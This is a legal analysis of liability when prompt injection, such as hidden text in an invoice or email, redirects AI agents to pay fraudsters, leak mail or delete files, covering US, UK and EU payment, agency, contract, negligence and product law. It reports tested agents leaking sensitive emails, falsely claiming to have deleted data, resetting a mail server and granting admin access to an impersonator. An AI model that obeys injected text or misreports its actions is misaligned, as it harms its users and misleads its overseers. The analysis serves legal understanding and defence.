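In law, the money in a bank account is a debt the bank owes its customer. The bank may reduce that debt by making payments the customer authorised. If it pays someone without the customer's authority, it has in principle spent its own money and still owes the full balance. Modern payment laws build on this idea, so a refund usually depends on whether the customer authorised the payment.

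It is easy to decide who bears the loss when a thief uses a stolen card, because the thief had no authority to use it. It is harder when a manipulated agent makes the payment, because the customer did allow the agent to make payments, though not to a fraudster. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have detailed refund rules, but lawmakers wrote them with human decisions in mind.

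### What counts as unauthorised in the United States

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) in 1978, when electronic payments were new. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation E, which covers personal accounts and such payments as debit card purchases and online bill payments. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

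1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers. Suppose a woman gives her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $50, and he withdraws $300. She is liable for the full $300, and for anything else he withdraws until she tells the bank he no longer has her permission. The regulation's official commentary mentions family members and co-workers but not software.

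The commentary treats access obtained by fraud or robbery differently. If a caller poses as the bank, tricks the woman into revealing her password and uses it to move her money, the transfer is still unauthorised. But if the caller persuades her to make the transfer herself, Regulation E generally gives her no refund, because she initiated it.

For unauthorised transfers, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report the problem.

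| When the consumer reports | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or password was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit for transfers made after the 60 days |

A consumer in the $500 tier can owe much less than $500. The consumer owes up to $50 for transfers in the first two business days, plus any later transfers that the bank proves an earlier report would have prevented, up to a total of $500. If a thief takes $640 on the day the consumer learns of the theft and nothing afterwards, a consumer who waits a week to report it owes $50. If the thief takes another $640 on the fifth business day, and the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented it, the consumer owes $500.

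Carelessness does not raise these limits, even when a consumer writes a PIN on the card itself, an example the commentary gives. The bank also has to prove that a transfer was authorised, as the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, notes in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). EFTA bars any agreement that waives a right it gives consumers.

### Who initiated the agent's payment

Suppose an American homeowner lets an agent pay household bills from her personal account. A fraudulent plumbing bill for $640 contains hidden text with a new account number, and the agent sends the money to that account. Her right to a refund depends on who initiated the transfer, and lawyers could argue for three answers.

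| Who initiated it | Argument | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner | Software is not a "person" under Regulation E, so the agent is only her tool | The homeowner |
| The agent's provider | A company is a person, and she gave it access to her account | The homeowner, until she tells the bank to stop accepting its transfers |
| The fraudster | The hidden text caused the payment, and she never gave the fraudster access | The bank, except for any share the homeowner owes under the limits above |

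The first answer resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the court treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon. But that case concerned an anti-hacking law. EFTA exists to protect consumers, so a court might well interpret it more in their favor.

The second answer seems the most natural if the homeowner shared her password, because the exception covers people who receive access and then exceed their authority. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes on this basis. But it also asks, without answering, whether authorising an agent counts as providing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent.

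The third answer best describes what went wrong, but it stretches the meaning of "initiated", because the fraudster never logged in or sent the bank a request. If a fraudster who tricks a consumer into making a payment has not initiated it, a bank will argue that one who tricks her agent has not either. The rule on access obtained by fraud offers little help, because the homeowner connected the agent willingly and the fraudster never obtained her password or token.

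The kind of access could also matter. A banking password is clearly an access device, but an OAuth token that only the agent's software can use might not be, because the definition covers means of access that the consumer can use. If a token falls outside the definition, the exception does not apply, and the bank would have to show that the agent had actual authority for this payment. A homeowner who had limited the agent to saved account numbers could then point to that limit, and might have a better claim than someone who shared a password.

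### Why a small business has less protection

In the United States, Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so the small business in the invoice example could not rely on it. Many business transfers instead come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment as the customer's own even if the customer did not authorise it.

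An exception applies if the business proves that the person who caused the payment was neither someone it had entrusted with payments nor someone who got access through its own systems or information. That would be difficult here, because the owner had connected the agent that made the request, and the agent used the owner's access.

Under Citi's online user agreement (2026), business customers accept that the bank's security procedures are commercially reasonable. The procedures check whether a request is genuine but are "not intended to detect errors in the content". If the name and account number on a transfer do not match, the receiving bank may pay by number alone, and the transfer may be final. So if an invoice had the right name but the wrong account number, the owner would probably lose the money.

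### Credit cards

For credit cards, Regulation Z limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use to $50 or the amount spent before the consumer notifies the card issuer, whichever is less. The limit does not rise if the consumer reports late, and the issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. The major card networks voluntarily reduce the consumer's liability to zero.

These protections do not apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear, at best, whether letting an agent make purchases creates such authority. If it does, the cardholder could have to pay when an agent orders 500 apples instead of five.

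Cards still have practical advantages because the networks let cardholders dispute some purchases through chargebacks, which can recover money from the merchant. American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases in November 2026, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. For people who use a bank account, the article suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss however the legal questions are resolved.

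Agents may also move payments to systems with weaker protection. Merchant fees help fund card protections, and an agent looking for the lowest price might choose a cheaper method, such as a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value). The Consumer Bankers Association warns that federal refund rules may not apply to some of these payments. Its members earn money from cards and bank payments, but the concern is reasonable because a user may not notice which method an agent picked until something goes wrong.

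### The terms US banks adopted in November 2026

In November 2026, several US banks that had already restricted what agents could do in customers' accounts began to address who pays for what agents do there anyway. Citi added a section on third-party AI agents to its user agreement, warning customers not to let such agents into their accounts. If a customer lets one in, Citi treats "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You".

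The section covers several different situations:

- **Manipulation.** If hidden text redirects an agent, the resulting payment is still an action taken by the agent, so Citi treats it as the customer's.
- **Mistakes and excess.** The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
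- **Leaked logins.** If the login details the customer gave an agent leak to other people or other agents, Citi treats whatever they do with those details as authorised too.

The terms therefore cover both prompt injection and at least some hacking. They are less clear about a stolen access token. The agreement defines login credentials as a user ID, password and biometric features, so the sentence on leaks might not cover a thief who has only a token.

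Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an agent's actions match the customer's instructions. It expects customers to monitor their agents and reserves the right to block an agent without notice. None of this applies to AI tools that Citi provides through its website or app, which gives customers a reason to choose the bank's agent over a competitor's.

In its section on security procedures, Citi already treats any access with a customer's login details as authorised, whoever uses them. The new section makes clear that this includes access by agents and by people who obtain the details from an agent.

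*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean summary of US news coverage, describes similar steps by other banks.

| Bank | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| PNC | Changed its terms on 18 November | Not responsible for what a third-party agent does after a customer gives it access |
| Citizens | Emailed customers in the same week | Customers answer for everything an AI assistant does |
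| Wells Fargo | New terms took effect on 24 November | Transactions by a customer's agent, including an AI agent, count as authorised even if the customer did not want or intend them |

Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), describes the bank's change as a clarification. Customers accepted the change by continuing to use the service.

### Whether the terms can override the statute

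Because EFTA forbids waivers, a bank cannot make an unauthorised transfer authorised by calling it authorised in a contract. Citi's terms therefore add little if Regulation E already places a loss on the customer, and they should have no effect on a personal account if it places the loss on the bank.

| What happened | Citi's terms | Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Authorised | Unsettled |
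| The agent misreads a $90 bill as $900 | Customer is responsible, unless the law provides otherwise | Customer probably bears the loss |
| A thief uses a password that leaked from the agent | Authorised | Probably unauthorised |
| The agent makes a payment after the customer tells the bank to stop accepting it | Authorised | Probably unauthorised |

Citi's sentence on leaks is the hardest to reconcile with the statute. The exception in Regulation E applies to transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access. The consumer gave neither access nor authority to a thief who takes the password from an agent's provider. The bank could argue that the customer was reckless to share the password, but negligence does not increase a consumer's liability under Regulation E.

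The last row shows another conflict. A customer can end the exception by notifying the bank, but Citi's section on agents doesn't mention this. The words "applicable law" don't clearly fix either problem, because they appear only in the sentence about mistakes and actions beyond the agent's authority.

The CFPB addressed a similar clause in 2021, in answers to questions about electronic transfers. It said that a bank could not rely on an agreement that removed Regulation E's protections if the consumer shared account information with a third party. These answers are guidance, not law, and they do not remove the exception for someone the consumer trusted with access. But they support the view that a bank must apply the regulation's test and not a broader one from its contract.

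The terms matter most in prompt injection cases because the statute is unclear. A bank can cite them as evidence that the customer knew the risk and gave the agent full authority. The homeowner can answer that actual authority depends on what she allowed the agent to do, which was to pay her plumber. 송 cites the news site Startup Fortune's assessment that no court or regulator seems to have tested how the rules apply to AI agents, and that no US government agency has publicly taken a position.

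A customer who reads a clause saying that every action the agent takes counts as authorised might not report a theft, even if the clause is unenforceable. A long delay in reporting can increase the customer's legal share of the loss.

### California's inquiry and the banks' reasons

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave agents access to their accounts. A day earlier, its *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) had reported wider interest among regulators in the same question. The inquiry does not establish that the banks' terms are unfair, and they remain in use.

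Fairness is a separate legal test from authorisation. Federal law prohibits unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, and California has similar laws. A regulator therefore would not need to decide who initiated a manipulated payment before objecting to a clause that misleads customers about their refund rights. It might also have to consider whether customers had any real choice, since they can rarely negotiate a bank's terms.

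Citi's spokesperson told reporters that, as third-party AI tools spread, the bank wanted customers to understand the risk of sharing login details or allowing access. The spokesperson said the change was meant to make clear that customers are responsible for activity through agents they have given access. This is fair as a warning about passwords, but it is a weaker justification for making customers bear the loss from a thief's transfers, because a warning cannot make that lawful.

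Banks also worry about the number of disputes. Customers who lose money usually turn to their bank first, even when a technology company made the faulty tool, and the Consumer Bankers Association expects inquiries to grow in proportion to the number of payments agents make. In a January paper, it described the law as uncertain and suggested private rules for all the companies involved, similar to those of the card networks. PNC, JPMorgan and Bank of America had taken part in the symposium that led to the paper. The November terms instead resolve the uncertainty in the banks' favour, at least as written.

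*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, so the first clear answer on who bears the loss may come from a court.

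### The invoice under Britain's rule on consent

British law gives the small business more ways to seek a refund of the £640 its agent paid the fraudster. One route covers unauthorised payments, and the other covers authorised payments that result from fraud. Both are open to microenterprises, broadly businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer may consent in advance but must do so in the form agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

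The bank would argue that the owner consented to a series of payments by setting up the agent, and that the fraudulent payment followed the agreed procedure and was below the owner's £1,000 limit. The owner would reply that the consent covered money owed to suppliers, not money for a stranger who had planted instructions in a bill. RUSI finds that the rules are unclear about which kind of consent a customer gives when setting up an agent.

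The bank's argument seems stronger if the owner placed no limit on who could be paid. A customer usually consents to the amount and account number in a payment order, not to the reasons for it. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a customer's instruction remains valid even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. But that customer had chosen to make each payment. The owner of the small business never saw the fraudster's account number, so the case does not settle what the owner consented to.

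If the owner had limited the agent to paying saved accounts and the bank had agreed to that limit, the payment would much more clearly fall outside the owner's consent. If only the agent's provider knew of the limit, the bank could argue that it received a valid order in the agreed form.

The bank must prove that the payment was authorised, and a record of a correct login may not be enough. Even if the payment was unauthorised, the owner could lose the refund if they had been grossly negligent in failing to keep their login details safe. The bank could argue this if the owner had shared a password against its terms. It is still unclear whether sharing a password with a well-known AI assistant is grossly negligent.

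### The invoice under the rule on push payment fraud

If the payment was authorised, the owner can try the second route. An authorised push payment is one that the account holder sends, rather than one a shop collects from a card. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims who sent such payments because of fraud, up to a maximum of £85,000. A bank may deduct up to £100, so an owner reimbursed for a £640 payment would receive at least £540. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

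The difficulty comes from the definition of this kind of fraud, which requires a fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money. A microenterprise counts as a consumer under this definition. But in the invoice example, the fraudster deceived the agent, and the owner may never have seen the invoice. RUSI notes that the rules contain no guidance on how to apply the definition when the target is software.

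A manipulated payment could therefore fail both tests. The bank might say that the owner authorised it through the agent, which would rule out the first route, and that the fraudster deceived only the agent, which would rule out the second. RUSI describes the payment as arguably too authorised for one set of protections and not "human-led" enough for the other.

The bank's two arguments are hard to reconcile. It argues that the owner consented to the payment because the agent's choice of account counts as the owner's. It also argues that it owes no reimbursement because the agent was deceived and the owner was not. If the agent's decision counts as the owner's, there is a good case that its mistake should too. This isn't in the reimbursement rules, but an interpretation that leaves a fraud victim covered by neither refund scheme seems hard to defend.

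The owner could also argue that the fraudster did deceive the business by passing off the invoice as a genuine bill, which led the business to pay it. This argument is stronger if the invoice also looked genuine to a person, and weaker if the visible page was harmless and the agent followed only the hidden text.

British banks often check whether the name on a new payment matches the account number and warn the customer if it does not. Under the reimbursement rules, a bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning. If the agent received the warning and continued without telling the owner, it is unclear whether the owner counts as having ignored it.

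The owner could take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints from consumers and microenterprises for free and can decide what is fair and reasonable. This is probably a more realistic way to recover £640 than going to court. A claim against the agent's provider would rest on other areas of law, including contract and negligence.

### The European Union's current and planned rules

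The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has almost the same test of consent, because Britain based its 2017 regulations on it. A European bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, but the customer may have to bear up to €50 if someone misused a lost or stolen means of payment. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can bear the whole loss. Banks can agree with business customers to drop some of these protections, although member states may treat very small businesses like consumers.

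The EU has no equivalent of Britain's general reimbursement scheme for authorised payments, so a business there that fails to show a manipulated payment was unauthorised has fewer ways to recover the money.

The owner of a manipulated agent might have a claim against the bank if it skipped a required check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer approves a euro transfer. If a bank fails to do this and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, it must refund the payer. The check would probably expose a fraudulent invoice in a plumber's name, unless the fraudster had an account in a similar name. But once the bank reports a mismatch, the risk generally passes to the payer, so an agent that continues anyway could leave its owner with the loss.

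Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new rules, including a Payment Services Regulation, on 27 November 2025. The regulation will apply only after formal adoption and a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments made in December 2026.

Under the new rules, a bank will have to refund a customer who approves a payment because a fraudster posed as that bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. This refund would not cover a customer deceived by someone posing as a plumber. According to Parliament's announcement of the agreement, payments that a fraudster initiates or changes will also be treated as unauthorised, and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount. That could help the owner if planting a new account number in an invoice counts as changing the payment. The invoice would still be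 a difficult case if the rule covers only fraudsters who interfere with the payment order itself.

### Likely results in four cases

The table assumes a personal account in the United States and the EU, and a consumer or microenterprise in Britain. "User-approved fraud" means the user saw and accepted the fraudulent payment details. "Undecided" marks points that no court or regulator appears to have settled for AI agents.

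| Case | United States | United Kingdom | European Union, under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen token | Bank probably pays, except for any share the customer owes for late reporting. **Undecided:** whether a token is an access device | Bank probably pays, less up to £35, unless the user was grossly negligent. **Undecided:** when connecting an agent is grossly negligent | Bank probably pays, less up to €50, with the same exception. **Undecided:** the same point |
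| Hidden text changes the payee | Customer is at serious risk, especially after sharing a password. **Undecided:** who initiated the payment | Refund possible by either route, but both could fail. **Undecided:** what the consent covers and whether deceiving an agent is enough | Refund only if the payment was unauthorised or the bank failed in a duty such as the name check. **Undecided:** what the consent covers |
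| The agent makes its own error | Customer probably pays. **Undecided:** whether an agent counts as a person given access | Customer probably pays, and fraud reimbursement does not apply. **Undecided:** whether the error falls outside the consent | Customer probably pays. **Undecided:** the same point |
| User-approved fraud | Customer usually pays, because the customer authorised the transfer | Banks usually reimburse up to £85,000, less up to £100, unless the user was grossly negligent | Customer usually pays. The new rules will add a refund if the fraudster posed as the customer's bank |

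## How agency, contract, negligence and product law apply

Refund rules cover only payments. A manipulated agent can also forward private mail, delete files or commit its user to a contract, and the people it harms then have to rely on more general law. The outcome can differ a great deal between cases like these, in each of which hidden text redirects the agent:

- A law firm employee's assistant forwards a client's confidential letter to a stranger.
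- A home user's assistant deletes a folder of family photos.
- A shopper's assistant signs up for a $480 annual subscription that she never wanted.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law applies when one person, the legal agent, acts for another, the principal. The relationship exists when the principal wants the legal agent to act for them and can control what the agent does, and the agent agrees.

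The two main ways a legal agent can bind a principal to a contract are through actual authority and apparent authority. A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. It has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct gives outsiders good reason to believe it is authorised, even if the principal has privately refused permission. Credit card rules also recognise apparent authority.

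Suppose a restaurant owner tells her buyer never to spend more than $2,000 on one order. A supplier who has dealt with the buyer for years, and doesn't know about the limit, sells him $3,000 of wine. The buyer had no actual authority for the order but probably had apparent authority, so the owner has to pay. She can then claim her loss from the buyer, who broke her instructions.

The unwanted subscription looks similar from the website operator's side. The operator receives a valid login and a saved card, and doesn't know what the shopper told her assistant. If the assistant were a person, the operator could argue that the assistant had apparent authority. That argument would fail if the operator had planted the hidden text, because the operator would have known that the shopper had not asked for the subscription.

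But software is not a legal person, so it can't agree to act for someone, own money or pay damages. The restaurant owner can recover her loss from the buyer, but the shopper can claim only against the attacker or a company such as the assistant's provider, which may never have agreed to act as her buyer.

### Whether an AI agent could meet a legal agent's duties

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents also could not do what US law requires of a legal agent. They examine four duties, drawing many of their examples of failure from tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026).

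| Duty | What the legal agent must do | What an AI agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal | Disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a stranger called the request urgent |
| Disclosure | Tell the principal what they would want to know | Told a researcher it had deleted some names that were still in its session context |
| Care | Show the skill that is normal for the role | Reset a whole mail server to delete one email |
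| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority given | Gave administrator access to someone who had copied the owner's display name |

Prompt injection is mainly a failure of loyalty in this scheme. A human broker who secretly favours the other side usually does it for a bribe or future business, so the law can deter it by taking away the profit. That doesn't work on an AI agent, which gains nothing from the attacker and has nothing to lose. Cheong and colleagues add that several companies shape the agent's behaviour, including the one that trained the model and the one that built the harness, and that the user has no contract with most of them.

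Their conclusion seems right, although the record of failures is the weaker argument for it, because a human agent who is careless or disloyal has breached a duty but is still a legal agent. The stronger argument is that a future model might pass all four tests and still be unable to consent or pay damages, and several companies would still control it.

Some scholars would instead treat the provider like an employer, who must pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Cheong and colleagues doubt this would work, because courts decide what falls within a job partly by considering human failings such as drunkenness or personal motives. They suggest strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for certain kinds of harm, and rules that make companies disprove a claim when they hold the evidence.

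### When the user has to answer for the agent

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, treat the person who delegates a task as the principal anyway and work out what US law might then require. They discuss three grounds for liability to outsiders:

- **Negligent selection.** The principal chose an agent without taking reasonable care.
- **Negligent supervision.** The principal failed to monitor or control the agent properly.
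- **Vicarious liability.** The agent did wrong within the scope of the relationship, and the principal has to pay even if the principal was careful.

The client whose letter leaked could use either of the first two against the law firm, which may have chosen an assistant that was unsuitable for confidential mail or let it write to any address. Gabison and Xian expect the required supervision to depend on the risk, so an agent that orders materials for a new public library needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. An assistant that handles confidential legal mail would presumably need a lot.

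Vicarious liability fits less well, because it normally depends on a wrong by another person, and software can't commit one. The firm could still be vicariously liable for its employee if she was careless in connecting the assistant.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US federal judge punished two lawyers and their firm after the lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI bore no responsibility, because the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information. No attacker was involved in that case, but the law firm in the example has a similar duty to its client to keep the letter confidential.

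Courts may also hold the software's supplier responsible. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), summarizing an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a discrimination case against the recruitment software company Workday. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it, which could make Workday directly liable. This was not a final ruling. The theory also may not extend to an assistant that leaks email, because it was applied under US discrimination statutes, which expressly cover an employer's agents.

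### How an agent binds its user to a contract

US contract law is simpler to apply to the subscription, because it treats the agent as the shopper's tool. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law for the states drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

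UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction without a person's review. The website's claim against the shopper would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant filled in the form and accepted the terms.
2. Under section 9, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, so the acceptance counts as the shopper's.
3. Under section 14, a contract can form even if nobody reviewed what the electronic agent did, so it doesn't matter that she never saw the terms.
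4. Ordinary contract law then decides what the terms are and whether she can cancel.

The official comments to UETA explain that the intention behind a contract made by an electronic agent comes from "the programing and use of the machine". This makes sense for one of the comments' examples, a computer that orders goods in response to inventory data, but less sense when a stranger's hidden text supplied the order. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let electronic agents act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

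The shopper could therefore argue that the order was the attacker's act, not hers. UETA lets people rebut attribution with evidence of forgery, and its comments mention claims that a hacker intervened. But a hacker normally forges an order without using the customer's software, and here the shopper's own assistant placed the order through her real account. A court would probably attribute the order to her and then consider whether she could undo it.

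### When the user can cancel

Section 10 of UETA lets a person cancel some mistaken orders. If someone types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that gives no chance to correct the number, they can cancel the order by reporting the error promptly, returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. The website's terms cannot remove this right.

The rule doesn't help the shopper, because it covers only mistakes that a person makes when dealing with the other side's machine, and here her own assistant made the mistake. A confirmation screen would also have defeated her claim, and the assistant might have clicked through it.

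Another part of section 10 could be more useful. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting changes and only one follows it, the one that did can avoid the effect of a change the procedure would have caught. For example, a shopper and a website might agree to use signed mandates, and the website might then skip the check. However, section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission, so the website could reply that the order arrived exactly as the assistant sent it.

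The shopper would otherwise have to rely on the general law of fraud and mistake. Under the usual US fraud rules, the result depends largely on who planted the text.

| Who planted the hidden text | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The website that sells the subscription | The shopper can cancel |
| Someone else, and the website knew or had reason to know | The shopper can cancel |
| Someone else, and the website acted in good faith and has already provided the service | The contract probably stands |

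If the contract stands, the shopper might bring a claim against the assistant's provider. The provider's terms could limit that claim, but not one by the law firm's client, who never agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit similarly says that agreements between AI vendors and the businesses that use their tools "do not bind consumers or regulators". PYMNTS reports that courts may also look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent.

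### A negligence claim against the provider

If a provider released a mail assistant even though its own tests showed that hidden text sometimes redirects it, an injured person suing the provider for negligence would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

**Duty.** California makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a 2025 bill analysis for the California Legislature. US courts readily find a duty where someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial, such as the cost of a subscription. Leaked email and deleted files fall somewhere in between, because they aren't physical injuries but involve more than lost money.

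**Breach.** A provider isn't negligent just because it released an assistant with a known weakness. The National Cyber Security Centre's article suggests that nobody can fully remove prompt injection, and if that's right, a careful provider can only reduce the risk. A claimant would do better to identify a precaution the provider left out, such as moving deleted files to a recoverable folder or blocking mail to unknown addresses.

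Courts usually judge a professional against others in the same field, but Cheong and colleagues point out that no such baseline exists for AI agents. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer. The provider's tests could help either side, because they show that the provider both foresaw the danger and tried to measure it.

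To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. This could be difficult if the precaution was an approval prompt. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, people approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, so a provider could argue that the owner of the photos would have clicked "allow" anyway. Causation would be easier to prove if the missing precaution was a recoverable folder, which would have saved the photos whatever the owner clicked.

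Gabison and Xian suggest that if a system is very complex or opaque, a court may decide that the harm "speaks for itself" and infer carelessness from it. A court seems less likely to infer this after prompt injection, because the attacker's text is another possible explanation for the harm.

**Damage.** The owner of the photos may struggle to put a price on them. Even if the value is agreed, the user's own fault can reduce the award. If the loss is $5,000 and the court finds the user 30% at fault for connecting the only copy of the files, the user would receive $3,500. If the user were 60% at fault, some states would award $2,000, while others would award nothing because they bar claims by people more to blame than the defendant.

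### Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation

The provider could also argue that the attacker, not its software, caused the harm. In negligence law, a stranger's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, so that someone whose earlier carelessness contributed to the harm is not liable for it.

US law generally makes an exception when conduct was careless because it created the risk of such a crime. If a hotel leaves its master key on the front desk and a thief uses it to enter a guest's room, the hotel can't escape liability just because the thief committed a crime, since preventing theft was the reason to guard the key.

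The same reasoning applies to a provider that left out a standard defence against hidden instructions. Attackers have used hidden instructions for years, and providers test for them, so it would be hard to argue that an ordinary attack was unforeseeable. The provider would have a better argument if the attacker had used a completely new method, or if the provider had been careless about something else, such as how accurately the assistant reads dates.

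When several companies contributed to the harm and a court cannot separate their shares, it may hold each liable for the full amount. The claimant could then collect from whichever company can pay, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46* (California Legislature). The section bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

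AB 316 probably matters more when an assistant overreaches without an attacker's involvement. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails, for instance, no outsider had told it to, so a defendant in a similar case might try to blame the software. After prompt injection, a provider would more naturally blame the attacker, or the user who granted too much access. AB 316 still allows both of those arguments, because defendants can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

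California's AB 316 bars users as well as developers from arguing in their defence that an AI acted on its own, so the law firm could not use that argument against its client. The client would still have to prove every part of an ordinary claim, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy excluded applications after travel. Another page of its website gave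 the correct rule.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, so Air Canada had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate. Moffatt, a customer, had reasonably relied on the chatbot and won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

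The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a chatbot that a company used to inform its customers, whereas a personal assistant deals with others on its user's behalf. If the shopper's assistant accepts a subscription, the website's owner could compare her to Air Canada, since she chose the software and sent it to the site. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because Air Canada could correct its chatbot and she cannot retrain the assistant.

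*Moffatt* is more useful to a user whose assistant gives false information. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the owner of the photos that it has backed them up, and the owner then wipes the original disk. Like Air Canada, the provider supplied the software that gave the answer, and the owner relied on that answer. The result might depend on whether the provider had warned users to check such answers.

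Reliance has to be reasonable, which would rule out claims by people who manipulate a chatbot themselves. A traveller who planted hidden text to make the chatbot promise a free flight could not honestly say they had trusted the promise.

### Product liability in the United States

Under product liability law, a claimant often does not have to prove carelessness. In the United States, courts usually apply strict liability to products and negligence to services, and whether a piece of software is a product or a service is a question of fact. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous.

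If a court treats the assistant as a product, the most relevant claims are defective design and inadequate warnings. For a design claim, the user often has to show that a safer alternative was practical and affordable. A system that blocks many legitimate tasks, as the strict checks in FIDES did, might not qualify. A harness that keeps deleted files for 30 days would be easier to defend as an alternative. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product liability theory.

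### Security defects under the EU's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers AI systems that run in the cloud and free products that a company supplies commercially. A provider cannot exclude this liability in its terms. If the provider is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

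A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Several of the directive's rules bear on prompt injection:

- A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.
- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes that people make when they lose concentration. This could cover a user who approves a bad request after dozens of harmless ones.
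- The existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect, so a claimant couldn't win merely by showing that a rival's assistant resists more attacks.

It remains uncertain whether an assistant is defective simply because hidden text can redirect it. A provider would argue that nobody can expect perfect resistance when experts consider it impossible. A claimant would reply that the test is what the public is entitled to expect, and that a person who asks for a summary of their mail does not expect a stranger's email to make the assistant delete their photos. The claimant's case would be strongest if the provider had left out a safeguard that most competitors use.

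The directive is clearer than negligence law about how an attacker's involvement affects liability. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. The directive's introduction gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award, for instance if they carelessly failed to install an update.

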